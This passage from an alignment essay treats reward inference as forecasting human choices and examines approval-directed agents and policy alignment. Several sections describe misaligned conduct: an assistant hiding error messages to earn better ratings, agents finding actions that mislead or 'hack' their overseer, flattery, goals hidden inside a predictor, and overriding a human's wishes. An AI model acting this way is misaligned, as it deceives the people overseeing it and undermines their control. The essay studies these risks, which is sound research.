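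Suppose an agent thinks that a person would choose coffee over tea, tea over cocoa, and cocoa over coffee, each with probability 0.7. These forecasts are coherent in de Finetti's sense, because the three choices are separate events and no opponent could guarantee a win by betting on them. But no ranking of the drinks agrees with more than two of the three choices, so under any distribution over rankings the three probabilities add up to at most 2, and these add up to 2.1. *Quantal Choice Analysis* (McFadden, 1976) gives the general version of this test. Adding the usual kind of random error doesn't remove the conflict, because every choice model of the form used here is equivalent to some distribution over rankings. An agent that only forecasts choices can keep these probabilities, but one that believes in a hidden reward has to treat part of the pattern as a different sort of mistake or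 make θ more complicated, perhaps by letting the value of a drink depend on which other drinks are offered.

People can also score forecasts. Suppose that one agent assumes β = 1, another assumes β = 2, and the human chooses coffee 73.1% of the time in the long run. Once both agents have seen enough choices, the first forecasts coffee with probability 0.731 and the second with probability 0.881. Under de Finetti's quadratic rule, their average penalties are 0.197 and 0.219. On the hidden-fact reading, the agents disagree about how reliably this human acts on their preferences, while on the forecast reading they disagree about how often the human will choose coffee, and the agent with β = 2 scores worse.

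Bayes' rule works the same way whether a hypothesis describes a hidden reward or a long-run share. In Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's 2026 model, for example, the robot updates a belief over possible goals after every human action, and one could reinterpret that belief without changing the update.

None of this answers the other objection in *The Specification Trap*, that assistance games turn descriptions of how people behave into standards for how the machine should behave. If anything, the forecast reading makes that objection easier to state.

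### Vetoes, edits and shutdown commands

Choices between drinks are an easy case because the human makes the same kind of choice repeatedly. An agent also learns from corrections, which come in many forms.

Suppose the agent brings tea without asking. The human can drink it or send it back for coffee, and sending it back is a nuisance that costs 0.5. Under the same choice model, a human who prefers coffee sends the tea back with probability 0.622, and a human who prefers tea does so with probability 0.182. Each value of θ now stands for a pair of long-run shares:

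| Value of θ | Share of free choices that go to coffee | Share of unrequested teas sent back |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 73.1% | 62.2% |
| Tea | 26.9% | 18.2% |

Before seeing anything, the agent gives a probability of 0.402 that the human will send the tea back. One free choice of coffee raises this to 0.504. If the human then sends the tea back, the probability of the top row rises from 0.731 to 0.903, and the forecast that the next free choice is coffee rises from 0.607 to 0.686. So through θ, observing either a choice or a veto changes the forecast of the other. Lang and colleagues describe a general framework, reward-rational choice, that treats comparisons, demonstrations and even the state in which the agent first finds the environment as evidence about a single reward function. A forecaster would call this partial exchangeability, with a separate series for each type of response and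 a joint prior connecting them.

Edits fit the same scheme but need more detailed forecasts. Someone rewriting a sentence in a draft can choose from a huge number of replacements, so the agent has to spread its probability over all of them, or over broad kinds of edit such as cutting and softening.

Shutdown commands are harder to forecast because a human may give only one a year, or none, and an agent that stays off sees no further responses. An agent's forecast of when the human would switch it off therefore depends almost entirely on other evidence, such as milder vetoes, and on whatever rule connects that evidence to shutdown.

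People also respond to what they see, which may not be what happened. Lang and colleagues describe an assistant that installs software and can hide the error messages when an installation fails. The user dislikes error messages, so they rate a hidden failure above a visible one. To predict that rating, a forecaster would have to define the situation by what is on the user's screen, and its predictions could then be very accurate even though the software didn't work.

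### What the translation requires

The coffee example met several conditions without anyone having to check them:

- responses are exchangeable within each type of situation;
- the series is long enough for a long-run share to mean something;
- the person does not drift;
- some rule links one type of situation to another.

What counts as one type of situation is often unclear. The philosopher Johanna Thoma describes someone who drinks coffee one day because they like the taste, and tea the next because they want to stay calm for an important meeting. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) adds an observer who has seen the person only on days without meetings. Choices on those days may be exchangeable with each other, but not with choices on meeting days. An agent that puts them all in one series will confidently serve coffee on a meeting day, when the person wants tea.

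*In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma, 2020) accepts that economists have to use people's beliefs to describe their options, but still defines preference by behaviour. As Beck reports it, Thoma's rule is to include a feature in the description if the person's choice would depend on whether they believed it was present. Beck objects that these are just the features the person's motives respond to, so the rule brings motives back under another name. This is a serious problem for an economist who wants to do without motives. I think it is less serious for a forecaster, who denies only that θ is a further fact and can treat nerves and meetings as evidence. But the forecaster still has to find the relevant features, which a record of ordinary days doesn't contain.

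In an assistance game, the agent's belief is one of those features. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac point out that a human who knows the prior can work out what the agent currently believes, and that the human's best policy will generally depend on it. Someone who sees that the agent is already sure about coffee may stop demonstrating that preference. The same tray of drinks is therefore a different situation once the agent's belief has changed, which happens after almost every informative response. This makes exchangeability a much better assumption for a human who is just having a drink than for one who is teaching the agent.

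The number of choices needed depends on the hypotheses. With only two possible shares, each choice multiplies or divides the odds by e, so a lead of five coffees gives odds of about 148 to 1. At two drinks a day, a bet on 1,000 choices would take more than sixteen months to settle. One person will never make a long series of choices about career or where to live. Economists often handle this by pooling data from many people. McFadden notes that a person who draws a new utility function for every choice is formally equivalent to a population of people with different but fixed utility functions, each of whom chooses once. Pooled data are enough to predict a market, but an agent that serves one person needs to combine them with that person's own record. For rare decisions, the forecast will depend mostly on the population's record.

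An agent's forecasts can allow for some drift in a person's preferences. The choices of someone who is slowly going off coffee aren't exchangeable, but Fortini and Petrone discuss a weaker condition: given the record so far, the forecast for the next response must be the same as the forecast for any later one. This guarantees that the forecasts and the observed shares approach a common limit. An agent can satisfy the condition while giving recent choices more weight than old ones, but it can't expect a change in a known direction, as we would when forecasting what a ten-year-old will drink at thirty.

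Researchers can look for drift in the data. Birnbaum (2012), in *A statistical test of independence in choice data with small samples*, proposed a way to distinguish a person whose "true" preferences change between groups of trials from one who draws at random from a stable mixture of preferences. The method counts how often the person's choices reverse between each pair of repetitions of the same questions. If the person's preferences changed halfway through, repetitions from the same half will agree more than repetitions from different halves, so the counts will vary more than chance would explain. Both people could choose coffee equally often overall, but that share would be a safe basis for forecasting only the person with the stable mixture. Drift is a further problem when the agent can cause it, because the agent may have a reason to do so.

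### Forecasts for a new type of situation

De Finetti's theorem on partial exchangeability leaves open how the forecaster's joint prior connects a new type of trial to the old ones. He recognised this gap and observed, in a passage that Fortini and Petrone quote, that if there are infinitely many types, a prediction will typically be about a new one, for which all the information is indirect.

Suppose two agents have watched the same person choose between coffee and tea, and both give coffee a probability of 0.607. One assumes that the person prefers drinks with more caffeine, and the other that the person prefers more bitter drinks. Coffee has more caffeine than tea and is more bitter, so the agents agree on every forecast about those two drinks. But cola has more caffeine than tonic water and is less bitter. If each agent applies its old forecast to a choice between these two, the caffeine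 agent gives cola a probability of 0.607 and the bitterness agent gives it 0.393. Watching more choices between coffee and tea would never show which agent is right.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe one kind of structure that would fill the gap. They assume that a person values a course of events by its features. Each feature has a weight, which is how much the person likes it, and the total value is the sum of each feature's strength times its weight. Suppose coffee scores 2 for caffeine and 2 for bitterness, and tea scores 1 for each. If the person rates coffee 4 and tea 2, we can infer only that the two weights add up to 2. A rating for tonic water, with no caffeine and a bitterness of 1, would determine both weights, and therefore the value of cola. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears when every combination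 of features that can occur is a linear combination of those the person believes are present in the cases they judge. The proof requires the modeller to know the features and how strongly the person believes each to be present. Lang and Forré acknowledge that nobody has a list of the features that a real person uses.

A forecaster can treat the weights in this structure as regression coefficients without believing in them, and can treat people's reasons in a similar way. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that a utility function can record that Miriam values being vaccinated and values not having flu, but not that she values the vaccine because it prevents flu. In a forecast, that reason would appear as a link between situations, such as the prediction that Miriam would probably stop asking for the vaccine if she learned it didn't work.

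The best-known test of such a forecast came in the early 1970s, when the economist Daniel McFadden tried to predict how many people would travel to work on BART, the San Francisco Bay Area's new electric railway, before it opened. As he recalled in Access Magazine, his team surveyed individual travellers and modelled how features such as waiting time and the distance to a stop affected their choices. They forecast that BART would carry 6.3% of work trips. The official forecast was about 15%, and the actual figure in 1975 was 6.2%. McFadden added that the team had been partly right for the wrong reasons, having overestimated how far people would walk to public transport and how much they would use buses. Because these errors may have cancelled out, this single success is weak evidence that the model had the right features, but it does show that a model of features can produce a useful forecast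 for an option nobody has yet been able to choose.

Choice models also contain linking rules that are easy to overlook. In the model used for the coffee drinker, adding a third option never changes the odds between the first two. McFadden describes people who are evenly split between a pony and a bicycle. If they are also offered a second bicycle that differs only in colour, one would expect half of them still to choose the pony and a quarter to choose each bicycle, but the model predicts a third for each option. If the agent offers the same coffee in a second, blue mug, the forecast that a coffee-lover will have coffee rises from 0.731 to 0.845. This error can appear even if the agent's forecasts were excellent for years before it offered the blue mug.

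The hidden-fact reading needs linking rules just as much, since a reward function defined only for coffee and tea assigns no value to cola. A realist does have a reason to expect the search for the right features to succeed, because they think those features exist, while a forecaster can only say which features have worked so far.

### Economists who treat utility as a summary of choices

Economists have argued about a similar reinterpretation since 1938, when Paul Samuelson set out to remove utility from the theory of demand and rely only on observable choices. According to Beck, the programme ended up giving economists ways to construct utility functions from records of choice. They now fit a utility function to observed choices and use it to predict choices from other sets of options. The forecast reading uses θ in much the same way.

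Some economists went further and held that a preference is just a pattern of choices. Hausman (2012) quotes Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer's remark that in the standard approach "utility maximization" and "choice" are synonymous, and argues against the view. Beck sets out two common objections. One is that choices reveal preferences only in combination with beliefs. Someone who eats a spoonful of wasabi thinking it is avocado has not shown that they like wasabi, and a prediction that they will do it again would probably be wrong. The other is that economists use preferences to explain choices, which they couldn't do if preferences were just choices.

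The objection about beliefs applies to the forecast reading in a milder form. A forecaster who ignores what people believe will score badly, so they have good reason to take beliefs into account. The objection about explanation matters less, because the forecaster doesn't offer θ as a cause. They can explain someone's choice of coffee by the person's taste for it, or by a bad night's sleep, without mentioning θ. The drawback is that "the human chose coffee because θ was coffee" no longer explains anything, although people who write about assistance games often talk that way.

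Random utility models, which describe choices with a probability distribution over preferences, are a closer match because they start with probabilities. Li (2021), in *Dynamic Random Choice*, considers the probabilities of a person's choices from every possible menu over several periods, given the earlier choices. A distribution over rankings, with one ranking for each period, represents those probabilities if one can predict each choice by conditioning the distribution on the choices before it, much as an agent updates its reward posterior. Li proves that such a distribution exists exactly when the probabilities meet a coherency condition, which requires that any combination of bets on choices that cannot lose, whatever the person's rankings, has an expected value of at least zero. The condition derives from de Finetti's 1937 work. So here too one can derive a distribution over preferences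 from forecasts. The circular forecasts about coffee, tea and cocoa would fail this condition. Forecasts would also fail if the menu offered on one day changed the overall probabilities of choices on another, so the representation excludes a person whose tastes depend on what the agent has been serving.

### Reward models as predictors of judgements

Machine learning researchers have put part of the forecast reading into practice. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes training agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots by showing people pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and asking which they preferred. A neural network predicted a reward for each moment. The choice model from the coffee example, with β = 1, then converted the two clips' total predicted rewards into the probability that a person would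 prefer each one. Training adjusted the network to make the collected human judgements as probable as possible, and the agent learned to maximise the predicted reward.

Christiano and colleagues call the reward estimate a "preference-predictor" and compare it with the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings gives the probability that one player beats the other. Few people think a player has a true Elo rating apart from how they would do against opponents. Several details of the method also make most sense as ways to improve forecasts. The researchers held back about 37% of the data from each predictor and used its performance on those judgements to decide how strongly to limit overfitting. They assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, because people make some mistakes even when one clip is much better. They also rescaled the rewards, since comparisons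 do not determine the zero point.

But the same paper calls the reward a latent factor that explains people's judgements, and describes the method as a special case of the game that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defined the year before. The mathematics fits both readings, so Christiano and colleagues did not need to choose between them.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) tested two choice models against human judgements. The usual model assumes that people compare the total reward in each clip of behaviour. The alternative assumes that they compare regret, which is how far the behaviour falls short of the best available. In a task where each step subtracts one point, two clips of equal length have the same total reward, even if one shows a vehicle heading for its destination and the other shows it driving away. The regret model predicted real people's preferences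 better and produced reward functions that led to behaviour better aligned with what people wanted. A forecaster would prefer the regret model solely because it predicted better, while a realist would say that it predicted better because it was closer to how people's rewards produce their judgements.

The closest precedent in writing on AI alignment is Stuart Armstrong's essay *Learning values, or defining them?*, which contrasts two uncertain questions. The first is whether a teapot is currently orbiting between Earth and Mars. This question has an answer even if nobody ever finds it. The second is who won the 1986 World Cup match between England and Argentina, in which the referee allowed a goal that Diego Maradona had scored with his hand. Everyone already knows the relevant facts about the match, but they still have to decide what "won" means. Armstrong thinks that most proposals for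 learning a person's true reward actually define it. People who believe they are estimating something real will respond to a flaw in their procedure by trying to make it converge better, when they should be asking whether it is a good definition of human values.

Armstrong's argument supports giving up the idea that the true reward is a hidden fact, but it doesn't lead to forecasts. A long-run share of choices would be one more procedure for defining what someone values, and Armstrong would ask whether the definition was a good one. A strict forecaster would answer that the share is only used to predict behaviour, not to define values. There seems to be no published defence of the full rereading, in which an assistance-game agent's whole posterior over rewards is only a forecast of choices and corrections. Anyone defending it has to combine de Finetti's theory of parameters, the economists'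 account of utility, the practice of fitting reward models to human judgements, and Armstrong's doubts about the true reward.

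## Approval-directed agents, which choose what the human is predicted to rate highest

An agent can also act on a forecast of human judgement without first working out what the human wants. Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper on learning rewards from video clips, proposed such a design in 2014. *Approval directed agents* describes an AI called Arthur and a human called Hugh, whom Christiano calls the overseer. Whenever Arthur has to act, it estimates the rating Hugh would give each available action if he considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating.

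### Rating an action instead of an outcome

An agent with a goal decides in roughly three steps:

1. Predict what would happen after each action, as far ahead as it matters.
2. Score each predicted future by how well it meets the goal.
3. Take the action with the highest expected score.

Arthur replaces the first two steps with a prediction of how Hugh would rate the action itself. Consequences still matter, but only as Hugh would foresee them, because he should give a higher rating to the action he expects to turn out better. In chess, an agent trying to win plays the strongest move it can find, while Arthur plays the move Hugh would think strongest after long study.

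Approval-directed and latent-reward agents sometimes make the same choice. Suppose the coffee drinker would rate being served their preferred drink 1 and the other drink 0. The expected ratings then equal the latent-reward agent's expected rewards, so both agents serve the same drink. But suppose the person also cares about sleeping well and wrongly believes that evening coffee doesn't keep them awake. A latent-reward agent that knows the coffee would keep them awake will serve something else, while an approval-directed agent will serve the coffee unless it expects that a few hours' thought would change the person's mind.

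A response-maximising agent would have a reason to flatter the person if flattery today made them rate everything more generously tomorrow. Arthur has no such reason, because it only compares the ratings of the actions it could take now. It would flatter Hugh only if Hugh, thinking it over, would rate the flattery highly.

### Where the rating comes from

In one version of the proposal, Christiano imagines a system that can give a probability to any English sentence. For each action, the program queries this system about how Hugh would rate the action from 0 to 1 if he understood the situation and had a few hours to think. It then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh never rates anything himself, so he can oversee many agents without effort. The programmer can switch to a wiser overseer by rewriting the query.

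Christiano worries that a long period of reflection could make Hugh lose interest in the real world or convince him that he was living in a simulation. A few hours at his desk under normal conditions is safer, because his thinking would have less time to become strange. De Finetti would have made a more basic objection, that a bet on this rating could never pay out because Hugh never gives it.

Another version learns from ratings that Hugh actually gives. At each step, Arthur takes the action with the highest predicted approval. Hugh can rate any action at any past step whenever he likes, whether or not Arthur took it, and Arthur then updates its predictions. So Arthur acts on a forecast of the rating Hugh will later give, if he gives one. This is close to what de Finetti called a conditional bet, which the bettors call off if the condition isn't met.

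Christiano compares this version with AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent with unlimited computing power that maximises its total future reward. A clever enough agent of either kind would learn that the numbers are whatever Hugh types in. AIXI would then try to control what gets typed, but Christiano expects that Arthur wouldn't. Arthur's forecast still depends on what it expects itself to do, because its actions affect what Hugh will do later. Christiano thought this version was promising but wouldn't have used it where the stakes were high.

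It is also the version closest to something people can build. In *Abstract approval-direction*, written about a year later, Christiano says he would prefer to train the agent on real human judgements. The drawback is that people would have to do the reflecting themselves, perhaps for a week at a time with help from existing AI systems, whereas a hypothetical overseer could think for much longer.

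Arthur can also use Hugh's approval to choose the steps of its own thinking. In chess, Hugh might rate Arthur's choices about which lines to explore, and those choices would then determine the final move. If Arthur makes billions of small choices a second, and picks each one as Hugh would after thinking hard about it, Arthur could play far better than Hugh. But approval can't guide every step. A program moves a number from one part of the processor to another because that is its next instruction, and working out whether Hugh would approve would itself require moving numbers around.

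### A bridge that might collapse

The agent's behaviour depends on how Hugh assigns his ratings, and one natural way of assigning them can be dangerous. In Christiano's example, Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge that Arthur thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing. Arthur also believes that Hugh knows whether it will collapse. Suppose the only alternative is a detour, and Hugh gives a rating of 1 to whichever action is actually better and 0 to the other. The expected rating is then 0.99 for crossing and 0.01 for the detour, so Arthur drives onto the bridge. Under this scheme, an action's expected rating is just the probability that it is the better choice, which doesn't account for how bad the outcome is if it turns out to be the worse one.

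Christiano offers two remedies and recommends using both. Hugh can judge by what Arthur knew, and give a crossing a high rating only if Arthur knew that the bridge was safe. Hugh can also make the ratings reflect the stakes. Suppose that the detour is 1 unit worse than a safe crossing and a collapse is 10,000 units worse. On a scale from 0 to 1, a safe crossing then gets 1, the detour 0.9999 and a collapse 0. The expected rating for crossing is still 0.99, which is now lower than the rating for the detour.

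However, a possible disaster takes up nearly the whole scale. If Hugh rounded to two decimal places, he would rate both the detour and a safe crossing 1.00, and Arthur would have no reason to prefer the direct route even when it knew the bridge was sound. Few people can rate actions to four decimal places. Hugh could avoid this problem by judging actions by what Arthur knew, but he would then have to understand what Arthur was thinking and which possibilities it had considered.

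Hugh could also wait to see how each action turned out and rate it on the result. But *MONA* (2025) points out that if an overseer waits for the final reward and bases the ratings on it, the result is ordinary reinforcement learning.

### Two boxes and a diamond

In *Abstract approval-direction*, an AI has to choose between boxes A and B, one of which contains a diamond. Christiano argues that predicting the overseer's opinion is as good as predicting where the diamond is if the overseer thinks for at least as long as the AI and has at least as much evidence.

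Suppose the AI's evidence makes it 70% likely that the diamond is in A. An overseer who had the same evidence and reasoned equally well would also say 70%, so the AI would choose A either way. Suppose the overseer can also shake the boxes. The AI might expect that, after shaking them, the overseer will be 95% confident in A with probability 2/3 and 20% confident in A with probability 1/3. The average is still 70%, so the AI still chooses A. The average stays at 70% whatever the extra evidence is, provided the AI expects the overseer to start from the same beliefs and update correctly. This is the martingale property that the posterior mean had in Doob's theorem.

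The argument fails if the overseer knows less than the AI. An overseer who hadn't seen the AI's evidence might think A had only a 40% chance. The AI would then choose B and find the diamond 30% of the time instead of 70%.

Christiano thinks one of the strongest reasons for preferring approval is that people can judge an action more easily than a whole future. To judge an action well enough to guide an AI, people need to know what the AI knows, but nothing more. Judging a whole future could mean evaluating billions of years of history in worlds alien to them, and they might have to become much wiser first. But even judging actions could be too hard. Christiano leaves open whether people, with help from AI assistants, can come to understand everything their AI systems understand.

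### The claimed advantages

The designers of an approval-directed agent don't need to settle as much in advance. *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld, 2019) describes one question that designers of other agents may have to settle, which is how an agent pursuing a goal should behave when, for example, someone has already acted on a prediction of its choice. Decision theorists disagree about the answer, and an agent with a fixed goal and a bad decision theory might never replace the theory. If the theory used by Arthur, an approval-directed agent, recommended something repugnant, its overseer Hugh would give that action a low rating. Christiano makes the same argument about prior probabilities, and about how to treat infinite values and tiny chances of enormous payoffs. Arthur can even change its own reasoning or its overseer if Hugh would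 approve. The difficult questions are therefore left to Hugh, who may not know the answers either but can put off answering each one until something depends on it.

Christiano also expects the design to fail gracefully. If Hugh rated actions carelessly out of apathy, Arthur would work carelessly, and people would soon notice. By contrast, an agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the mistake, because people who found it would try to correct the goal. Christiano acknowledges that Hugh might approve of actions that conceal the problem. The argument is most convincing when Hugh's errors are random or lazy, because if he consistently gives high ratings to something harmful, Arthur will consistently do it.

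The third advantage is that the agent should accept correction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, imagined an AI that considers taking its user's brain apart to learn what the user wants. An approval-directed AI would reject this plan because it could easily predict that the user wouldn't approve, and Christiano thinks it would obey a firm instruction to switch off for much the same reason. He admits that the design doesn't explain how an agent should reason about its own possible mistakes, and leaves that to the overseer too.

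### Whether the overseer limits the agent

Christiano accepts that the quality of Arthur's decisions "is limited by the minimum of Arthur's ability and Hugh's ability", because an action has to look good to both of them. One reply is that Hugh's hypothetical self can have far more time than the real one, as well as powerful computers and many assistants. Another is that Arthur could advise Hugh on his ratings, or oversee a more powerful successor. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes later work by Christiano and Ajeya Cotra on chaining approval-directed agents in a hierarchy to make the judgements of the human at the top more accurate.

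Yudkowsky doubts that such arrangements can work. He asks how people who start out knowing only arithmetic, and who each have one day, could together invent an advanced method of calculus-based optimisation. He suspects they could do it only by carrying out the steps of a program none of them understood, and then their good intentions would not affect what it did. Christiano replied that he and Yudkowsky disagree about how far difficult thinking can be divided into small parts, and that experiments on simple tasks could help settle the question.

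Steven Byrnes (2026), in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, wants to keep the idea of approval-directed agents without iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), the training method Christiano designed for them, which Byrnes thinks won't work very well. He sees two unsolved problems. A person considers several plans a second in everyday life, so a useful number of AI systems would need billions or trillions of ratings. A learned substitute for the overseer would have to supply them, and its ratings might differ from the real person's. The substitute would also have only a human's knowledge. An AI working on new kinds of nanotechnology might have to decide whether to explore "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances", a phrase Byrnes made up to stand for an idea that no present-day human has an opinion about.

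The limit is less restrictive than it sounds when good answers are easy to recognise. Someone who could never find the factors of a very large number can check proposed factors by multiplying them, and would approve of a machine that gave the right ones. The limit is much more restrictive in fields such as long-term strategy, where a person may be no better at judging a plan than at thinking of one.

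### Goals inside the predictor

To predict Hugh's ratings, Arthur has to decide which calculations to do. It may choose them because they help it predict well, in which case it already has a goal. Christiano calls this probably the most important question to follow up. If the predictor is a capable planner, the designers may have moved the dangerous part of the system into the predictor, where they can't see it.

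Christiano's answer is to make the internal steps approval-directed too, so that Arthur does a calculation because Hugh would rate that decision highly. *Abstract approval-direction* compares this with the simpler rule of choosing each internal step to raise the final action's rating. Christiano prefers to give each step its own standard of approval, but he doesn't think the simpler rule would be disastrous, because an error in the agent's internal planning could cause trouble only within a single decision, and a bad action would still get a low rating at the end. This is reassuring if actions are small, but less so if one action can be a long plan or a large piece of software, since a single decision can then do a great deal of harm.

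A related problem arises when engineers train agents by searching through many candidates and keeping those that score well on approval. An agent that maximises reported approval in tests may not do so elsewhere, just as evolution selected humans for reproductive success without making them care reliably about it. Christiano at first concluded that such a search probably couldn't produce approval-directed agents. He later withdrew that conclusion and came to think that gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, probably could. Agents may still behave differently in real use than in tests, but this problem affects agents trained to have goals just as much.

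### Actions that mislead the rater

Hugh will make mistakes, and an agent that searches for the highest rating will tend to find them. Suppose one in a million possible actions would fool him into giving a perfect score. An agent that considers ten random actions per decision would come across one of these about once in 100,000 decisions, but an agent that considers ten million would almost always find one.

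Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that people should abandon designs that motivate an agent to get high marks from an evaluator. Turner compares two children. One wants to do whatever his mother would judge to be hard work, and the other wants to work hard. The first child has a reason to look for things he expects his mother would mistake for hard work, whether or not she is there. The second may deceive himself by accident, but he isn't trying to. Turner thinks the problem is fairly mild when an agent has only a few actions to choose from, but he expects it to become serious once a single action can be as complicated as three paragraphs of English.

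If a system is much smarter than its overseers and is trained to get high approval from them, Yudkowsky expects it to find ways to hack them by default, because people aren't secure systems.

Christiano concedes much of this. He writes that if the agent learns from people's actual ratings, it will have an incentive to choose actions that distort a person's judgement as soon as the person looks at them, and that some researchers consider this fatal to the approach. He replies that the incentive operates only when the agent shows an action to a human, not when it carries the action out. He also wants the overseer to be smarter than the agent and able to see how it reached its decisions. He adds that if Hugh approves each step of Arthur's thinking, Arthur won't look for misleading actions, because Hugh would give that search a low rating. This last reply answers Turner most directly, since it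 removes the search. But it relies on approved steps adding up to a capable and well-behaved agent, and Christiano has said that whether they will is his largest concern about the scheme.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, questioned whether Turner's alternative is any safer. An agent that wants diamonds rather than high ratings still has to choose plans by predicting how many diamonds they will produce, and a powerful search could exploit errors in those predictions too. Shah thinks safety depends entirely on how well the evaluating part of the system notices that a plan is a trick. Turner replied that training matters as well, because an agent trained to pursue high ratings will have had much more practice at fooling its own evaluator than one that has learned to pursue diamonds.

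Byrnes offers an analogy in the design's favour, building on an earlier essay by Abram Demski. An agent that tries to maximise the output of a human's evaluation has a reason to deceive or brainwash the human. But if the agent uses the human as they are now to evaluate its plans, a plan to brainwash them gets a low score. Byrnes thinks people who take pride in their honesty work in a similar way. Suppose that Alex admires Hugh, who loves honesty. Alex could impress Hugh by tricking him into thinking that Alex is honest. But the Hugh whom Alex imagines while making the plan is appalled by it, so Alex is inclined to drop it. Byrnes concludes that this kind of motivation is possible in a highly intelligent mind, but says he doesn't know whether it leads to a safe design. The motivation protects Hugh against plans he would recognise as deceptive, but not against plans good enough to fool the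 imagined Hugh as well.

### Judging actions by the human's own beliefs

Demski proposed a related idea in *Policy Alignment*, an essay from 2018. He first called it "policy approval" but dropped the name because it sounded too much like Christiano's proposal, which he considers similar but distinct. Suppose that a human has coherent beliefs, P_H, and values, U_H, and that a robot has its own beliefs, P_R. The robot has seen evidence e and is considering action a. A robot that has learned the human's values would normally

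choose a to maximise Σ P_R(s | a, e) U_H(s)

where the sum runs over the possible states of the world, s. Demski thinks the human would want it to

choose a to maximise Σ P_H(s | a, e) U_H(s)

Here P_H(s | a, e) is the probability the human would assign to s on learning that the robot takes action a when it has evidence e. The human's beliefs therefore replace the robot's own.

For example, a plan might be worth 10 to the human if it succeeds and −20 if it fails, while doing nothing is worth 0. The robot gives the plan a 90% chance of success, and the human gives it 10%. The plan's expected value is then 7 by the robot's beliefs and −17 by the human's. If there is no time to settle the disagreement, a robot that judges the plan by its own beliefs will carry it out even though the human firmly opposes it, and a robot that uses the human's beliefs won't. The second robot still relies on its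 own beliefs to estimate what the human believes and values, and it can get those estimates wrong, but it can't override the human just because it is confident about the plan.

Part of Demski's argument is that behaviour may not reveal where a person's beliefs end and their values begin. Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker discovered a way to change someone's probabilities and values together without changing any of their preferences, which Demski calls Jeffrey–Bolker rotation. Here are two descriptions of the same commuter:

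| What happens | Probability (first description) | Value (first description) | Probability (second description) | Value (second description) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the train, arrives early | 0.25 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.667 |
| Takes the train, arrives on time | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Drives, arrives on time | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Drives, arrives late | 0.25 | −1 | 0.125 | −2 |

On the first description, the commuter thinks driving makes them late half the time. On the second, they think it makes them late a third of the time but mind being late twice as much. The commuter takes the train either way, because the train is worth 0.5 and driving −0.5 on the first description, and the train is worth 0.4 and driving −0.667 on the second.

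The second description comes from multiplying each row's probability by 1 + U/2, where U is the value in that row, and dividing the value by the same factor, so probability times value stays the same in every row. Any group of rows whose average value was u now has an average of u/(1 + u/2). This increases with u, so the groups rank in the same order as before.

The ambiguity depends on how the theory treats actions. *coherent care* explains that the Jeffrey–Bolker theory treats an action as an event the agent can make true, whereas Leonard Savage's theory treats it as a function from states of the world to outcomes. Savage could determine a person's probabilities because he assumed that an outcome is worth the same to them in every state. De Finetti's bets need a similar assumption, that a pound is worth as much to the bettor if they win as if they lose. Demski's rule can rank the robot's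 actions without either assumption, because both descriptions of the human give the same ranking.

Shah replied that a helpful AI should sometimes act on knowledge the human lacks. For example, an AI that knows the winning lottery numbers should buy the ticket, even if it can't explain how it knows and the human would rather it didn't buy one. Demski answered that this depends on whether the human has reason to trust the AI's beliefs about lotteries. If so, they will approve of a policy of buying tickets in such cases, and the AI will buy one. Otherwise, they have no reason to want an AI that spends their money on beliefs they consider unreliable.

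Shah also worried that an AI that judges actions by human beliefs might not be able to exceed human intelligence, just as an AI that copies what a human would do can't. It could explain its plan until the human agreed, but this would change the beliefs that were supposed to guide it, and the AI would then be aligned to something it could manipulate. Demski thinks an AI guided by human beliefs could still do things the human couldn't, because it could search through far more plans, or rely on a planning program or forecasting method that the human trusted more than their own judgement. He concedes that people can easily be wrong about which programs to trust.

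Another commenter suggested a compromise in which the AI acts on its own beliefs but asks for clarification whenever its choice differs too much from the one human beliefs would support. That would be sensible for most disagreements, but not for the one in Demski's example, where there is no time to ask.

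## Whether forecasts alone settle what the agent should do

Two agents can agree on every forecast about a person and still serve that person different drinks. Changing one number in the coffee and tea example shows this.

### Reversing the sign of β

β has been positive so far, which means the human tends to choose the drink they prefer. Suppose instead that β = −1. The human then tends to choose against their preference, so a coffee-lover picks coffee with probability 0.269 and a tea-lover picks it with probability 0.731.

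The human picks coffee. Starting from even odds, the agent now gives a probability of 0.731 that the human prefers tea. It forecasts that the human will pick coffee next with probability 0.731 × 0.731 + 0.269 × 0.269, or 0.607, the same as before. But tea has an expected reward of 0.731 and coffee only 0.269, so this agent serves tea.

More observations only make the two agents more confident in opposite decisions. After three coffees, both forecast another coffee with probability 0.709, but the agent with β = 1 rates coffee 0.905 above tea, while the agent with β = −1 rates tea above coffee by the same amount. De Finetti's quadratic rule will always give them identical penalties because their forecasts always match.

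An agent could also be unsure of the sign of β. Suppose it starts out 90% sure that β = 1 and 10% sure that β = −1. "Prefers coffee, with β = 1" and "prefers tea, with β = −1" predict the same choices, so no choice can change their relative probability. As the human keeps choosing coffee, the agent's probability that the human prefers coffee approaches 0.9, its prior probability that β = 1, and never goes higher.

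Corrections would help the agent tell a coffee-lover with β = 1 from a tea-lover with β = −1, but only because the agent assumes that nuisance is bad for the human. In the earlier example, sending back an unrequested tea was a nuisance that lowered the human's reward by 0.5, and the coffee-lover did it with probability 0.622. The tea-lover would do it with probability 0.818, because they choose against their dislike of nuisance as well as their taste in drinks. If the tea-lover instead gains 0.5 from the nuisance, the probability is 0.622 again, because reversing all of the human's rewards along with the sign of β always leaves the choice probabilities unchanged.

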